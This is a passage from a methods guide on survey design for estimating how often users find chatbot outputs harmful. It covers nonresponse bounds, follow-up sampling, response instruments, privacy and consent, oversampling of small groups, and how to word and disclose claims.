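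With 300 respondents and a 25 per cent response rate, the margin of error is ±37.5 points around the middle of the range if nonrespondents could have given any answer. Adding respondents barely changes this margin unless the response rate rises. Chooi cites a poll with a reported error of about 3 points, but a measure of this kind gives 49.

A range from 7.5 to 82.5 per cent is too wide for most decisions, but a modest assumption narrows it. If between 20 and 45 per cent of non-respondents would say "harmful", the share of all users who would say so lies between 7.5 + 0.75 × 20 = 22.5 per cent and 7.5 + 0.75 × 45 = 41 per cent. The organiser has to justify the assumed limits of 20 and 45 per cent, and a reader who disagrees can substitute other numbers.

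**Random follow-up** replaces some of the assumption about non-respondents with evidence. Suppose 750 of 1,000 invited users have not answered, and 30 per cent of the 250 who did said "harmful". The organiser picks 100 of the 750 at random and makes a greater effort to reach them, with telephone calls and better pay. If 60 respond and 40 per cent of those say "harmful", the estimate for all users is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 40 = 37.5 per cent. The views of the other 40 remain unknown, but the range without assumptions about them is now 25.5 to 55.5 per cent, less than half as wide as before. This range does not include sampling error, which is considerable with only 60 follow-up respondents.

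Expecting 60 of the 100 to respond may be optimistic. Even academic surveys that spend months in the field struggle to reach response rates of 40 per cent (Bailey, 2025, *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*). If only 30 of the 100 responded, the range would still be more than 50 points wide.

The organiser also cannot assume that people who answer late resemble those who never answer. Li, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data*, studied a postal survey sent to 8,000 addresses after the 2020 US election. Among people who replied to the first request, 87.9 per cent said they had voted, compared with 81.9 per cent of those who replied to the second. Official turnout implies that only 42.4 per cent of those who never replied had voted. Some of that gap may come from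 non-voters who claimed to have voted, but a pollster who assumed that non-respondents voted at the same rate as late repliers would have greatly overestimated turnout.

Li, Ying and colleagues assumed that voting affected people's willingness to reply by the same amount at the first and second requests. Their corrected estimates came very close to official turnout, although the survey data alone can't show whether the assumption is true.

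A **randomised response instrument** is something the researcher assigns at random that changes how likely people are to respond but has no effect on their opinions. For example, a company could send half of its selected users a plain invitation and the other half one with a payment. In the invented example below, 300 of every 1,000 users would call an output harmful.

| Invitation | Of 300 who see harm, respond | Of 700 who don't, respond | Response rate | Respondents who say "harmful" |
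|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30 | 140 | 17% | 17.6% |
| With payment | 120 | 420 | 54% | 22.2% |

The company sees only how many people gave each answer. Because users were assigned to the two groups at random, both groups should hold the same opinions, so the higher figure in the second group is a sign that people who see harm are harder to recruit. If seeing harm reduces the odds of responding by the same factor under both invitations, here 0.44, the only true share that fits the data is 30 per cent.

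Bailey tested the idea in 2019 on an Ipsos panel recruited from random addresses. Of the 1,805 people who got an ordinary political survey, 61 per cent answered a question about voting. Of another 1,768 who could choose between politics, sports, movies and health, 22 per cent chose politics and answered. The estimated share of Americans certain to vote was 75 per cent with standard weighting and about 57 per cent with Bailey's method, which was closer to usual turnout in midterm elections. The two methods gave similar results for approval of Donald Trump among the whole sample.

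The assumption of a constant factor can fail. If only 200 of every 1,000 users saw harm but the payment attracted those users especially strongly, the table would show the same numbers of answers, and the method would still give an estimate of 30 per cent. *A new paradigm*, a post in the series *Survey Statistics* (2025), discusses this concern, citing the statistician Sharon Lohr, and quotes Shiro Kuriwaki's remark that "no leverage comes for free". The method also needs an invitation that substantially changes the response rate. In the email survey of researchers described in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), incentives and two reminders raised the rate only from 1.9 to about 4.5 per cent. Bailey warns that weak instruments and small samples give wide margins of error.

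Random invitations still have an advantage over quotas, but refusals make it smaller than textbooks suggest. An organiser who invites people at random has a list of those who didn't answer, can approach some of them again, and can measure the effect of changing the invitation. An organiser who advertises for volunteers usually doesn't know who saw the advertisement. In *Contemporary Polling and Nonignorable Nonresponse* (2024), Bailey calls the random method "random contact", because pollsters choose at random whom to approach, but who replies isn't random.

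### Privacy, exposure and people who are hard to reach

Real conversations may contain medical details, names of relatives or secrets from work, so the safest design has users rate their own conversations inside the service and send back only the rating. Before strangers read a conversation, the company needs the user's consent and has to remove anything that identifies people. Both steps affect the result, since users may refuse to share the conversations that upset them most, and a reply may seem less cruel without the personal details.

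Testers agree to look for harmful material, but randomly selected users have not. Asking users about their own experience does not expose them to new harmful material, although it may bring back bad memories. If they must judge outputs, the organiser should describe the material plainly, let them skip any item, use few items per person and offer support afterwards. An independent ethics committee should approve the plan, as the Alan Turing Institute's committee did for the UK survey.

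A warning at the start protects people but may drive away those who see the most harm. One solution is to invite people to a survey about their experience with the service, tell them that it has an optional part with upsetting material, and put that part last. The organiser can then compare the earlier answers of people who decline that part with those of people who continue.

Minors need a separate study. Many surveys, including the Ada Lovelace Institute's, cover only adults and can't support claims about younger users. In *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 482 teenagers aged 13 to 17, drawn from a random-sample panel, what had happened to them in the past four weeks. They found that 13.5 per cent had seen unwanted sexual images online and 9.6 per cent had met content encouraging self-harm. The survey took from February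 to December 2025, and its size allows only rough comparisons between age groups. But it shows that researchers can learn about harm to minors without showing them harmful outputs. Requiring parental consent may affect who takes part. For example, teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents may not want to ask for permission.

Language can exclude more users from a study than age does. If most of a service's users write in languages other than English, the study needs questions and items in those languages, and native speakers to check that "harmful" means roughly the same in each. If the budget covers only English, the claim should cover only people who use the service in English.

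Studies need to oversample small groups to estimate their views precisely. If a group makes up 4 per cent of users, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 40 of its members, which gives a margin of error of more than ±15 points. An organiser can recruit 200 instead, which reduces the margin to ±7, and give each a fifth of the normal weight in the overall result. This differs from filling a quota because the organiser still selects people at random within the group.

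Even a large survey panel may have too few members of a particular group. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted at least 380 Black respondents, but the panel it used, after comparing nine survey providers, had only 353 Black members. The institute invited all of them, and 198 took part. It also warns that broad labels such as "Asian" combine communities with very different experiences.

### What to disclose and how to word a claim

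Readers can judge a claim only if they know how people and outputs entered the study. A report should disclose:

- the people the claim covers, including their country, ages, languages and the product they use, and the source of any population figures
- the wording of the invitation, the pay and any content warning
- how many people the organiser invited, and how many answered, skipped items, quit or failed quality checks
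- how the organiser chose the outputs, and whether they came from attacks or ordinary use
- the exact question and instructions, and whether raters had also attacked the system
- the number of ratings per person and per item
- the weights, the effective sample size and whether that figure allows for selection bias
- who paid for the study and who could stop its publication

Survey companies already publish many details of their methods. Verasight's *How often people see unwanted or harmful content while scrolling* (2026) gives its question wording, dates, weighting targets and a margin of error of ±3.3 points for 1,000 adults. It also says the panel combines people recruited at random with people reached through online targeting. The margin is harder to interpret without knowing how many respondents came from each source.

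Vague descriptions of recruitment can mislead. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, describes a panel provider that said it recruited "by invitation", which turned out to include banner ads on social media. Clients may also be unable to check a provider's work. The Bible Society said it had no access to the systems YouGov used to detect ineligible respondents in its churchgoing survey, and had to rely on assurances. An organiser should ask for rejection counts before signing a contract.

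The American Association for Public Opinion Research allows researchers to report measures of precision for non-random samples only if they explain the model behind those measures and how they checked its assumptions. Langer quotes the association's advice to avoid claims of "representativeness" for volunteer panels. Researchers can instead describe a red team as "recruited by quotas for age and sex".

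In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021), Meta objected to a newspaper's report that teenagers blamed Instagram for anxiety and depression, because the finding came from focus groups of 40 teenagers who were already struggling. Companies should apply the same standard to findings that favor them, such as a report that their testers found little harm.

The wordings below use invented figures.

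| Evidence | A claim it could support |
|---|---|
| One documented case | "The system can produce this reply, and one tester found it hurtful." |
| Quota red team | "Of 300 testers recruited by quota, 38 per cent called the reply harmful. The share among users is unknown. It would be 29 to 47 per cent if people who see harm were between 1.5 and 0.68 times as likely to join as others." |
| Quota red team and small random sample | "On 40 items that both groups judged, testers said 'harmful' 10 percentage points more often than randomly selected users who responded." |
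| Red team, random sample of users and logs | "For the types of failure the red team found, users would judge about 1.4 outputs per 1,000 conversations harmful. Other types would add to this." |
| Panel screened for users | "An estimated 12 per cent of British adults who use chatbots remember a reply in the past month that they considered harmful to them." |
| Random sample of a system's own users | "Of 20,000 users invited at random, 5,000 answered, and 6 per cent of them reported a harmful reply in the past week. If the rate among the others is between 5 and 10 per cent, the figure for all users is 5 to 9 per cent." |
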